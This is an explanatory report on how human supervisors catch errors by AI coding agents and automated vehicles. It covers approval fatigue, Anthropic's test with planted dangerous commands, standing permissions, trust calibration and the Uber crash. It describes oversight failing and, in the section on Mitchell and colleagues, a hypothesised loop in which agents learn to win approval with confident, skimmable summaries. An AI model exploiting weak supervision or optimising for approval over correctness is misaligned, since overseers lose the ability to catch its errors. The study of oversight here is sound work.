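Eye movements still contain some information about attention. Ficarella and colleagues found that they could predict people's response speed better than chance, and that blinks, eyelid opening and other features helped distinguish a tired watcher from a disengaged one. But with only 12 participants, the study is a long way from a working test of whether a supervisor would step in.

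Victor's drivers had a few seconds to react to an obstacle in plain view. A developer reading a command can take as long as they like, but the danger may be far less obvious. Both have to conclude that the agent is wrong when a long run of correct behaviour suggests that it is right.

### Effort and skill

The tasks discussed so far mostly required supervisors to notice something. Checking an agent's judgement also requires them to think through the case themselves, and they have less reason to do so when the agent is better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). Each reviewed 44 CVs to identify the candidates with the best mathematical ability. Some worked alone, while others received recommendations from an AI system whose quality Dell'Acqua randomly varied.

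The recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker one. They spent less time on the CVs and were more likely to simply accept the candidate the AI recommended. Recruiters with the weaker AI put in more effort and got better at working with it, and the more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. The experiment measured the accuracy of the final choice rather than a catch rate, but accepting a recommendation without examining it is equivalent to not stepping in. Because recruiters did this more often with the better AI, improving an agent can lower its supervisor's catch rate.

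People's effort also depends on what the system shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, people checked whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. Working alone, they were right 75.1% of the time on average, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time.

The researchers then picked out 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had little confidence. It was right on only 60.5% of them, while the majority verdict of the human checkers was right on 71.3%, so these are cases where a supervisor has something to add. People relied on the fact-checker too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When it displayed only search results and quoted evidence, it helped them where it had been right and did not hurt them where it had been wrong.

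The difference makes sense if a ready-made verdict lets people skip reaching their own, but it did not last. As the checkers gained practice, the evidence alone stopped helping them, and the displays that included a verdict made them less accurate. An operating company that tests a supervision screen once, with new staff, may get a result that no longer holds a few months later.

Supervisors can resume their effort as soon as they have a reason to, but they need practice to recover a lost skill. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that operators who rarely take over get little practice, so their manual skills deteriorate. When they must take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, and they need more skill than an operator who does the job every day. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that seldom need a person to step in, may require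 the greatest investment in training.

The clearest recent measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the large bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of about a fifth.

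The patients were not randomly assigned, so part of the drop may reflect differences between the two groups or a change in the doctors' workload. Still, a decline of that size within months is hard to dismiss among doctors who had done thousands of examinations. These doctors were examining patients themselves, not supervising an AI, but noticing a polyp that the AI has missed takes the same skill. If that skill has weakened, even a fully attentive doctor will overrule the AI less often, and the falling count will look like a sign that the AI needs less correction.

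### How far the experiments carry over

Much of this evidence comes from people watching disks, pointers and simulated gauges, often for less than an hour and with nothing at stake. Klein and Feltmate concede that the research is somewhat unrealistic, partly because psychologists have designed tasks to test theories of attention. People who supervise agents at work can take breaks, talk to colleagues and vary what they do. A test of 1,053 people approving a coding agent's commands is closer to a developer's job, but few other studies are like it.

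Laboratory tasks are dull, which is a serious objection to the studies of time on watch. The objection is much weaker against the work on complacency, because Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency when people were busy but not when they had only one display to monitor. A supervisor whose day is more varied than Mackworth's test may avoid the decline he measured and still neglect the agent in favour of other work.

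Short experiments could overstate or understate how much a supervisor's attention drops when failures are rare. Participants in a simulator have no reason to fear a crash, which probably makes them less careful than a real test driver. But they also see far more failures than a real supervisor does. Klein and Feltmate reproduce three detection curves from tests with about 30 signals an hour, and even there detection fell to between half and three-quarters by the end. Gouraud and colleagues note that people who operate systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of any failure. An experiment lasting an afternoon cannot reproduce that experience.

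Reports from working pilots suggest that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of NASA's database of aviation safety reports, in which 77% of the incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. But the figure covers only flights on which something went wrong, so it does not show how often pilots relied on automation just as heavily without incident. It therefore cannot be used to estimate a catch rate.

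Some studies find little or no decline in detections over time. Broadbent and Gregory (1963) did not observe any. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, published in 2025, reports two experiments in which people tracked a target as if driving while also responding to signals, for about 12 minutes. When the decline began depended on the measure used and on how quickly the signals arrived. Greenlee and colleagues found a 7% drop in one study and a 30% drop in another, though the task was nearly the same. There is therefore no standard percentage for correcting an intervention rate for fading attention.

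The vigilance decrement also varies between people. Hemmerich and colleagues note that it does not always appear and is clearer in group averages than in individuals. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online about their attitudes to monitoring automation and how often they would check it in imagined situations. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.42, so attitudes accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in how often people said they would check, even though both measures came from the same questionnaire. A company would struggle to identify attentive supervisors by asking about their attitudes.

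## How much do people catch when they approve a coding agent's actions?

Developers who supervise a coding agent through approval prompts ought to catch a good share of its errors, because the agent waits for each answer. In August 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people answer Claude Code's prompts and a test of how often they refuse a dangerous command.

### Commands and plans

Anthropic reported that users reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for upcoming work.

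An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users approved 93% of prompts. It describes approval fatigue, in which people who are repeatedly asked to approve actions stop paying close attention to them. Between the two posts, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure, and the drop could come from a better agent, more fatigued users or a change in which actions trigger a prompt.

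According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, but most prompts in commercial products are a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 user reports and linked 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Even a short command can start a script whose contents the user never sees.

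Reviewing a plan also lets developers check what they care about most. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. About 65% chose a misunderstood task or a wrong direction, 54% a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% a risky or destructive command. Developers know better than anyone what they wanted and can compare a plan with it, but to judge a command they have to work out what it will do.

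Anthropic's percentages pool all users, and the people who ask for plans may be the careful ones. Wu and colleagues could check whether careful reviewers also approve actions carefully, because they asked each person about both habits. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among less careful reviewers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

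The same person can therefore scrutinise code and wave commands through, so a single intervention rate cannot describe how closely they supervise.

### One dangerous command per tester

To measure the catch rate for commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered the agent's prompts as they appeared. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. This was a seeded fault, an error planted to see whether the supervisor notices it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

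Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. With that many people, chance would shift the figure by only about two percentage points either way.

Anthropic ran the same commands through the automated check it was about to make the default on several plans, and the check blocked 937 of them (89%). It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped 6 that it allowed. Both therefore stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. If the testers had also reviewed every command the check allowed and made the same decisions, the total caught would have risen from 937 to 943.

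The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That resembles the decline Mackworth measured, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to plant the command or how many testers were in each group, so the size of the fatigue effect is uncertain.

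Anthropic also leaves out how often the testers refused ordinary commands. Someone who refused one prompt in eight at random would stop about 13% of dangerous commands without reading any of them. If the testers refused about 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code's users do, they were more than four times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, so a few must have recognised the danger.

### What a 3% refusal rate can and cannot show

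A 3% refusal rate doesn't mean that the agent asks for the right thing 97% of the time. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 asks for permission to do something dangerous, and that people refuse 3% of all prompts and 13.6% of the dangerous ones. By the formula for the intervention rate, they refuse 30,000 of every million prompts, and only 136 of those are dangerous. They refuse the other 29,864 for other reasons.

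The table keeps those other refusals fixed and varies the catch rate. The frequency of dangerous commands is invented.

| Catch rate | Dangerous commands refused | Dangerous commands approved | All refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 950 | 29,914 | 2.99% |
| 13.6% | 136 | 864 | 30,000 | 3.00% |
| 89% | 890 | 110 | 30,754 | 3.08% |

From the first row to the last, the number of dangerous commands that users approve falls by almost 90%, while the refusal rate rises by less than 0.1 percentage points. A company that runs the agent and tracks only refusals would not notice the drop in dangerous approvals.

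The 3% refusal rate sets only a very loose limit on the agent's errors. Refused errors cannot exceed 3% of prompts, so if people catch 13.6% of dangerous actions, at most 22% of prompts could be dangerous, which anyone who uses a coding agent already knows. The refusal rate is more useful as a measure of how often people object to what the agent proposes, for whatever reason. A jump from 3% to 10% after an update would be worth investigating.

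The approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a 97% rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex. A careful developer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were sensible. The evidence for inattention comes from the planted commands.

### Prompts that never appear

A supervisor who is tired of prompts can give the agent a standing permission to take a certain kind of action without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly, by June 2026. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules nearly that broad, though it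 is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned approval prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 80 reports, out of its 290, in which users let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

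*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports similar figures for Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, from a week of interactive sessions in the command-line version. Users approved 97.1% of permission requests, the closest match to Anthropic's 97%, although Amazon too was launching an automated reviewer at the time. Prompts were off from the start in 13.4% of sessions. Kiro asked for permission before only 15.8% of its actions, so the 2.9% of requests that users refused made up less than 0.5% of its actions.

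Standing permissions can move the refusal rate per prompt and the refusal rate per action in opposite directions. Suppose a developer's agent takes 1,000 actions and asks for approval of 200, and the developer refuses 6. The developer then grants a standing permission that covers 100 of those prompts, including 2 of the 6 they would have refused. When the agent does the same work again, the developer refuses 4 prompts out of 100. The refusal rate per prompt has risen from 3% to 4%, which could look like closer supervision, but two more unwanted actions go ahead. The refusal rate per action has fallen from 0.6% to 0.4%, which could look like an improvement in the agent.

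The 97% figure doesn't include sessions with prompts off, since they contain no prompts to approve, but these sessions do affect how many errors go uncaught. If people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in three-quarters of sessions and none in the rest, they would catch about 10% overall, and standing permissions would lower that further. Developers who work without prompts can still interrupt the agent, so the actual drop may be smaller.

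People may read approval prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a version of this idea on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading recent bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

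The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the people who wrote them were less strict about the prompts that remained. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. Their overall block rate for these actions was about 20 percentage points lower, mostly because they had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved the actions when prompted.

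The approval rates are hard to compare because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that people pay closer attention when they see fewer prompts.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic's testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to read the prompt than a developer whose own database is at stake. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Anthropic calls the participants "professional testers" in its text and "developers" in a chart caption, so it is hard to tell how many approve an agent's commands in their daily work. Each person also saw just one planted command, which Anthropic describes only as clearly dangerous. The average over 1,053 encounters is a solid estimate for that group and those commands,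 but it cannot distinguish testers who would have caught most dangers from those who would have caught none.

The company also had a product to launch, since the experiment appeared in the announcement that made the automated check the default. Its earlier post reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic wrote there that the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The experiment doesn't contradict that judgement, because it compares the check with a typical tester rather than a careful one.

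Anthropic backed up the experiment's findings with data from real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety system flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm, and all the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

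The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it does not show how often harm occurs under each arrangement. For example, each arrangement might have the same number of sessions, with serious harm in 10 of them. If the safety system flagged 160 of the manual sessions and 420 of the others, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4% respectively, even though the risk was identical. People who choose to keep manual approval may also be doing riskier tasks.

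Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the same design, but independent tests with other designs have produced much higher catch rates as well as a similar one. In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved or refused a coding agent's commands under time pressure and caught about two-thirds of the threats over more than 40,000 plays. Yan's participants who judged every action stopped about 60% of the unrequested ones.

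Bad actions were common in both tests, making up about 34% of the commands in the game and 39% of the actions in Yan's simulation. The players also knew they were looking for threats, which made them suspicious of harmless commands, some of which they blocked about half the time. Only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

The players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands. These are probably the nearest equivalent to Anthropic's clearly dangerous commands, of which testers missed 86%. Rarity explains part of that sevenfold gap, but it raised misses only about fourfold in the search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. Much of the rest probably comes from whether people expect a threat. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks to do with AI agents that the researchers had secretly compromised,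 and did not tell the participants to look for danger. Only 8.6% noticed.

A developer at work resembles Anthropic's testers more than the game's players, since dangerous commands are rare and arrive without warning. The stakes at work are higher, though, and many developers say they adjust their attention to the risk. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges. Almost half (48%) said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they had grown less careful over time and 21% said they approved by default. People tend to overrate their own diligence, so the catch rate may still be low, but these answers are a reason not to apply the 13.6% figure to every developer and every kind of command.

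The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't keep them safe. He pointed out that the automated check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its defences against attackers who plant instructions for the agent.

Records from real projects can show whether people approve more over time, but not how many errors they catch. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) written by AI agents in 2025. The share approved rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth. Approvals of human-written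 changes in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think that habit under a growing workload fits this pattern best, because reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting just as closely. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, which weakens this argument. The researchers did not measure code quality, and they concede that they cannot rule out improvement in the agents.

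## Does growing trust loosen supervision or aim it better?

A reviewer who approves more of an agent's work over time may have become careless, or may have learned that the agent is reliable. Telling the two apart requires comparing the reviewer's trust with the agent's reliability.

### Trust that matches the agent

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Calibrated trust matches the agent's abilities, overtrust exceeds them, and distrust falls short of them. Their review gives the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of overtrust. Its crew did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of distrust, the review describes operators in some paper mills who rejected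 automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

A supervisor who trusts the agent too much becomes laxer, as described earlier, and the low intervention rate makes the agent look better than it is. Distrust raises the rate and makes the agent look worse, so a high count can come from a supervisor who is hindering the agent. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, point out that drivers who distrust an automated car will keep control of it even when the automation would drive more safely.

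The intervention count is also a poor measure of trust. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and they list factors that affect whether one leads to the other, including workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the automation on. A developer with a deadline may approve an agent's work with little review even if they don't trust the agent at all.

A supervisor's trust can also match an agent's overall reliability but not its reliability on each kind of task. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how well a person's trust distinguishes between the different things a system does. Suppose an agent makes 900 file edits, of which 1% are wrong, and 100 database changes, of which 10% are wrong, for 19 errors in all. Two supervisors each spot every error in the actions they check. One checks a random half of all actions, which takes 500 checks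 and catches 9.5 errors on average. The other checks a random 20% of the edits and 90% of the database changes, which takes 270 checks and catches 10.8 errors on average. The second supervisor trusts the agent more overall, letting 73% of its actions through unchecked, but still supervises it better.

### What experienced users of Claude Code do

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 study that experienced Claude Code users make this kind of shift. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran in full auto-approve, where the agent acts without asking permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

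Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users rely on interrupting instead. Experienced users may also have a better sense of when to step in. Anthropic concludes that they "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight".

Some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if users' habits within each mode stayed the same, because users in auto-approve have no prompts to refuse and can only interrupt. If people interrupted three times as often in auto-approve as with prompts on, the move from 20% to 40% auto-approve would raise interruptions from 5% to about 6.4% of turns. To explain the whole rise to 9% this way, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approve and only 1% with prompts on. Something else probably changed as well. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks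 that need more human input.

Experienced users may also have longer turns, which give them more to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had Claude rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. A novice's prompt typically set off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12. If turn lengths in the February study differed by that much, interruptions would have fallen from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though interruptions per turn rose.

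But much of the gap between novices and experts comes from the kind of work they do. After adjusting for that and other differences, Anthropic found only 9% more actions for each step on its five-point expertise scale, or about 41% from bottom to top. With that figure, interruptions per action would have risen by more than a quarter. Knowing a subject is different from having used the tool for months, so neither calculation settles how interruptions per action changed. They do show that the claim "experienced users interrupt more" depends on measuring interruptions per turn.

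The people at 750 sessions are also an unusual group. The study covered users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Users who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before. So the comparison is partly between different people, as well as between the same people at different times.

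Anthropic's figures for its own staff look like better evidence that the agent improved. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, or 39%, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. How much of the drop this explains depends on the actual success rates, but Anthropic reports only that they doubled. If success rose from 30% to 60%, the failure rate fell from 70% to 40%, or 43%, which is enough to account for the fall in interventions. If success rose from 10% to 20%, the failure rate fell from 90% to 80%, or only 11%, and the staff's catch rate would have had to fall by about 31% to account for the rest. These estimates treat failed sessions as a rough stand-in for errors and ignore needless interventions.

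The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention average covers all sessions. Claude judged how difficult each session was and whether it succeeded, and it may have missed the same mistakes when grading that it missed while doing the work. The model, the product, the tasks and the staff's experience all changed during those months, so nobody can tell from these figures how much each contributed to the 39%.

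One pattern in Anthropic's data does point to the supervisors. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and it grew smoothly even when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people were building trust and attempting more ambitious work, and that the product was improving. This is reasonable, though it concerns one turn in a thousand. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

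### When the agent asks first

Claude Code also pauses on its own to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that it did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for pausing, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% of pauses were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval before acting.

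An agent's clarifying questions can replace interventions. Suppose an agent meets ten ambiguous instructions, guesses each time, and gets five wrong. The user notices four of the wrong guesses and steps in. A newer version asks about all ten instructions and carries them all out correctly. Interventions fall from four to zero, but the user has answered ten questions instead of correcting four mistakes. The agent is better because it recognises when it doesn't know something, but it doesn't need less human help.

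A turn also ends when the agent asks a question, so asking more often splits the same work into more turns and lowers the interruption rate. If users interrupt 9 of 100 turns, and the agent then splits 20 of the 100 turns in two by asking a question, the same 9 interruptions are spread over 120 turns and the rate drops from 9% to 7.5%.

More questions aren't always better, because an agent that asks about everything would bring back the fatigue that comes with approval prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as planning mode may affect how often it stops.

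### The case that supervising wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are much more pessimistic about people handing more over to agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using an agent for a long time weakens the abilities a person needs to supervise it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person using an agent has their own job to do and must also follow the agent's plans, tool choices and intermediate results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. People cope by taking shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. When the agent rarely needs help, its supervisor also loses track of the state of the work and, as Bainbridge warned, gets out of practice.

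They also describe how this could affect the agent itself. Developers often train and evaluate agents using signals from users, such as approvals. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make later supervisors even less likely to object. Interventions would then fall because the agent had become better at winning approval. Mitchell and colleagues therefore consider declining disagreement, whether over time or as tasks become more complex, a possible sign of growing acquiescence.

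Anthropic's figures fit this account poorly, because people who are drifting out of the loop should interrupt less as they gain experience. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that interrupting an agent is different from scrutinising it. Developers may stop an agent that is slow or heading the wrong way, which shows they were watching at least some of the time, and still miss a subtle error in code that passes its tests.

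Mitchell and colleagues do not measure a decline in anyone's catch rate either. They draw on decades of research on other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts and early studies of AI use, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The training loop is a hypothesis, and they describe it as potential. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while a person using an agent is expected to authorise its actions as a plan unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. This is a good reason to expect people to learn more slowly, but not to expect that they won't learn at all.

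Anthropic advises governments against requiring human approval of every action, and Mitchell and colleagues similarly want developers to reserve approvals for decisions that need human judgement. They disagree about whether people will direct their attention to the right places on their own. Anthropic sees signs that experienced users do, while Mitchell and colleagues expect attention to fade unless developers and employers add deliberate pauses, breaks, rotation and practice without AI.

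### When checking less is the right choice

Neither side's evidence establishes how much checking an agent needs. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove a supervisor was complacent. Someone who checks as often as they should will still miss some failures, so calling a supervisor complacent requires a standard for how often they should check.

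A simple standard compares the cost of a check with what it can be expected to save. A check is worth making when

probability of an error × chance that the check catches it × harm avoided > cost of the check

In this example, a developer's agent edits files and runs commands on a database. A check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors. A missed error takes 40 minutes to repair in a file and 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, in the database. The table shows the expected saving from each check before and after an update makes the agent five times more reliable. The figures are invented.

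| Action | Error rate | Harm if an error escapes | Expected saving per check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edit, old agent | 5% | 40 minutes | 1.6 minutes | Yes |
| File edit, new agent | 1% | 40 minutes | 0.32 minutes | No |
| Database command, old agent | 5% | 6,000 minutes | 240 minutes | Yes |
| Database command, new agent | 1% | 6,000 minutes | 48 minutes | Yes |

The developer should stop checking edits once the error rate falls below about 3%. Over 1,000 edits, checking all the old agent's work takes 1,000 minutes, and repairing the 10 errors that escape takes another 400. With the new agent and no checks, 10 errors still escape and take 400 minutes to repair. Checking all the new agent's edits would take 1,080 minutes, including repairs. When the developer stops checking, the intervention count falls from 40 to zero, even though the agent's error rate has fallen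 only fivefold and just as many errors escape as before.

For database commands, errors are harmful enough that checking is still worthwhile despite the agent's improvement. The error rate would have to fall below about 1 in 4,800 before the developer could reasonably skip the check. If the developer caught only 13.6% of errors, like Anthropic's testers, the threshold would be about 1 in 800. A less effective check stops being worthwhile at a higher error rate, but a low catch rate is also a reason to improve the check, for example by showing what a command will do, or to reduce the harm by keeping backups.

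Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls from limited context, and even a reversible mistake does damage if nobody notices it in time. Still, a supervisor who concentrated on the irreversible actions could ignore most of what an agent does.

The rule's weakness is that the supervisor has to know the agent's error rate. People learn that rate largely by checking, so a developer who stops checking edits won't notice if the next update brings it back to 5%. A few random checks are worth making even when each one takes more effort than it saves, because they keep the estimate up to date.

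The rule's answer also depends on whose harm counts. Suppose the error rate for database commands has fallen to 0.1%. A check is then worth 4.8 minutes if all 6,000 minutes of repair count. If the developer bears only a tenth of that harm and colleagues or customers bear the rest, the check is worth about half a minute to the developer, who will be tempted to skip it. Even if the developer's trust in the agent is perfectly calibrated, their checking then falls short of what everyone else needs.

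Laboratory evidence suggests that people don't always monitor automation efficiently. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of the tasks was automated. In that model, the best rate of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier experimental data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently, by the model's measure.

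### Test drivers and precaution

A test driver's whole job is to watch the car, so checking it takes little extra effort, and so does taking the wheel. A missed error, however, can kill someone. If a collision were 1,000 times as bad as a needless takeover, a driver should take over whenever the chance of a collision exceeded about 1 in 1,000. Most of those takeovers would turn out to be unnecessary, even though the driver's trust was perfectly calibrated.

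*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) attributes the many precautionary takeovers in the test reports described earlier to insufficient trust, but they may equally reflect good judgement about the stakes. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) report in *Autonomous Vehicles* that the companies trained their test drivers rigorously and told them to take control as often as they felt necessary, including for comfort. Google then reported only the 69 manual takeovers that safe operation had required. Its simulations indicated that 56 of these would not have ended in a collision, but it still classed them as safety-critical for reasons such as reading traffic lights properly or yielding to pedestrians.

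Dixit and colleagues also looked for signs of trust in the first California reports, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. In months when the cars' own systems disengaged more often per mile, drivers also took over more often by choice. The correlation was 0.73, or 0.82 for cumulative rates. They attribute this mainly to trust, since drivers who have seen a car fail are quicker to take over.

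If that is right, drivers will voluntarily take over less often from a car that hands over control less often, even on roads where it drives as badly as before. But the correlation has other possible causes. A month on difficult streets would raise both rates, whatever drivers thought of the car. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz reported the two kinds of disengagement separately, and their overall rates were about 1.1 and 980 per 1,000 miles. Combining data from companies with such different rates produces a strong correlation even if drivers' trust doesn't change.

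Dixit and colleagues also found that drivers reacted more slowly as a company's cars accumulated miles, which they attributed to trust growing with better technology and more experience. The correlations were weak, at 0.122 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.161 for Google, so accumulated miles accounted for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times, which averaged about 0.83 seconds. California's rules timed the reaction from the moment the car alerted the driver to a failure, so the finding doesn't show whether drivers became worse at noticing the errors that determine the catch rate, those the car failed to detect.

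Later studies disagree about whether drivers or cars account for the trend in disengagements. Ward describes an analysis of reports up to 2019 in which disengagements by the cars became rarer as miles accumulated, while the rate of manual takeovers stayed high. The drivers may still have distrusted an improving car, or they may have kept a sensible safety margin. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) cites another study in which people initiated only 25% of the disengagements and the share initiated by the cars grew month by month. Song and colleagues note that before 2018 not every company clearly recorded whether the driver or the car had initiated a disengagement. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the records.

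## How do company rules and product defaults change how often people step in?

A supervisor's trust affects how often they step in, but the company's rules can matter just as much. The company tells supervisors when to act, how many machines to watch and whether anyone will check on them. As described earlier, Google's test drivers could take control as often as they felt necessary, while Uber expected much more restraint. The two companies could have tested identical cars on the same road and recorded very different intervention rates.

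### Uber's rule

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, describes what Uber asked of its test drivers. They had to watch the road, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take control in an emergency. But Uber expected them to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not because the software had made an error or misidentified an object.

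Such a rule lowers the share of sound actions that drivers stop (f in the formula for the intervention rate), as intended. It also lowers the catch rate (h), because drivers leave alone any error that isn't about to cause a crash.

Uber had designed the car around the same expectation. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The driver got no alert during that second. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking in autonomous mode, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

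The car's sensors picked up the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. At 44 mph the car needed about 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop, so a driver who waited for the software to detect an emergency could not have stopped in time.

Even late braking might have saved the pedestrian. Volvo simulated the crash with its own system, which would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations because slowing down gave her time to get clear. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin to respond.

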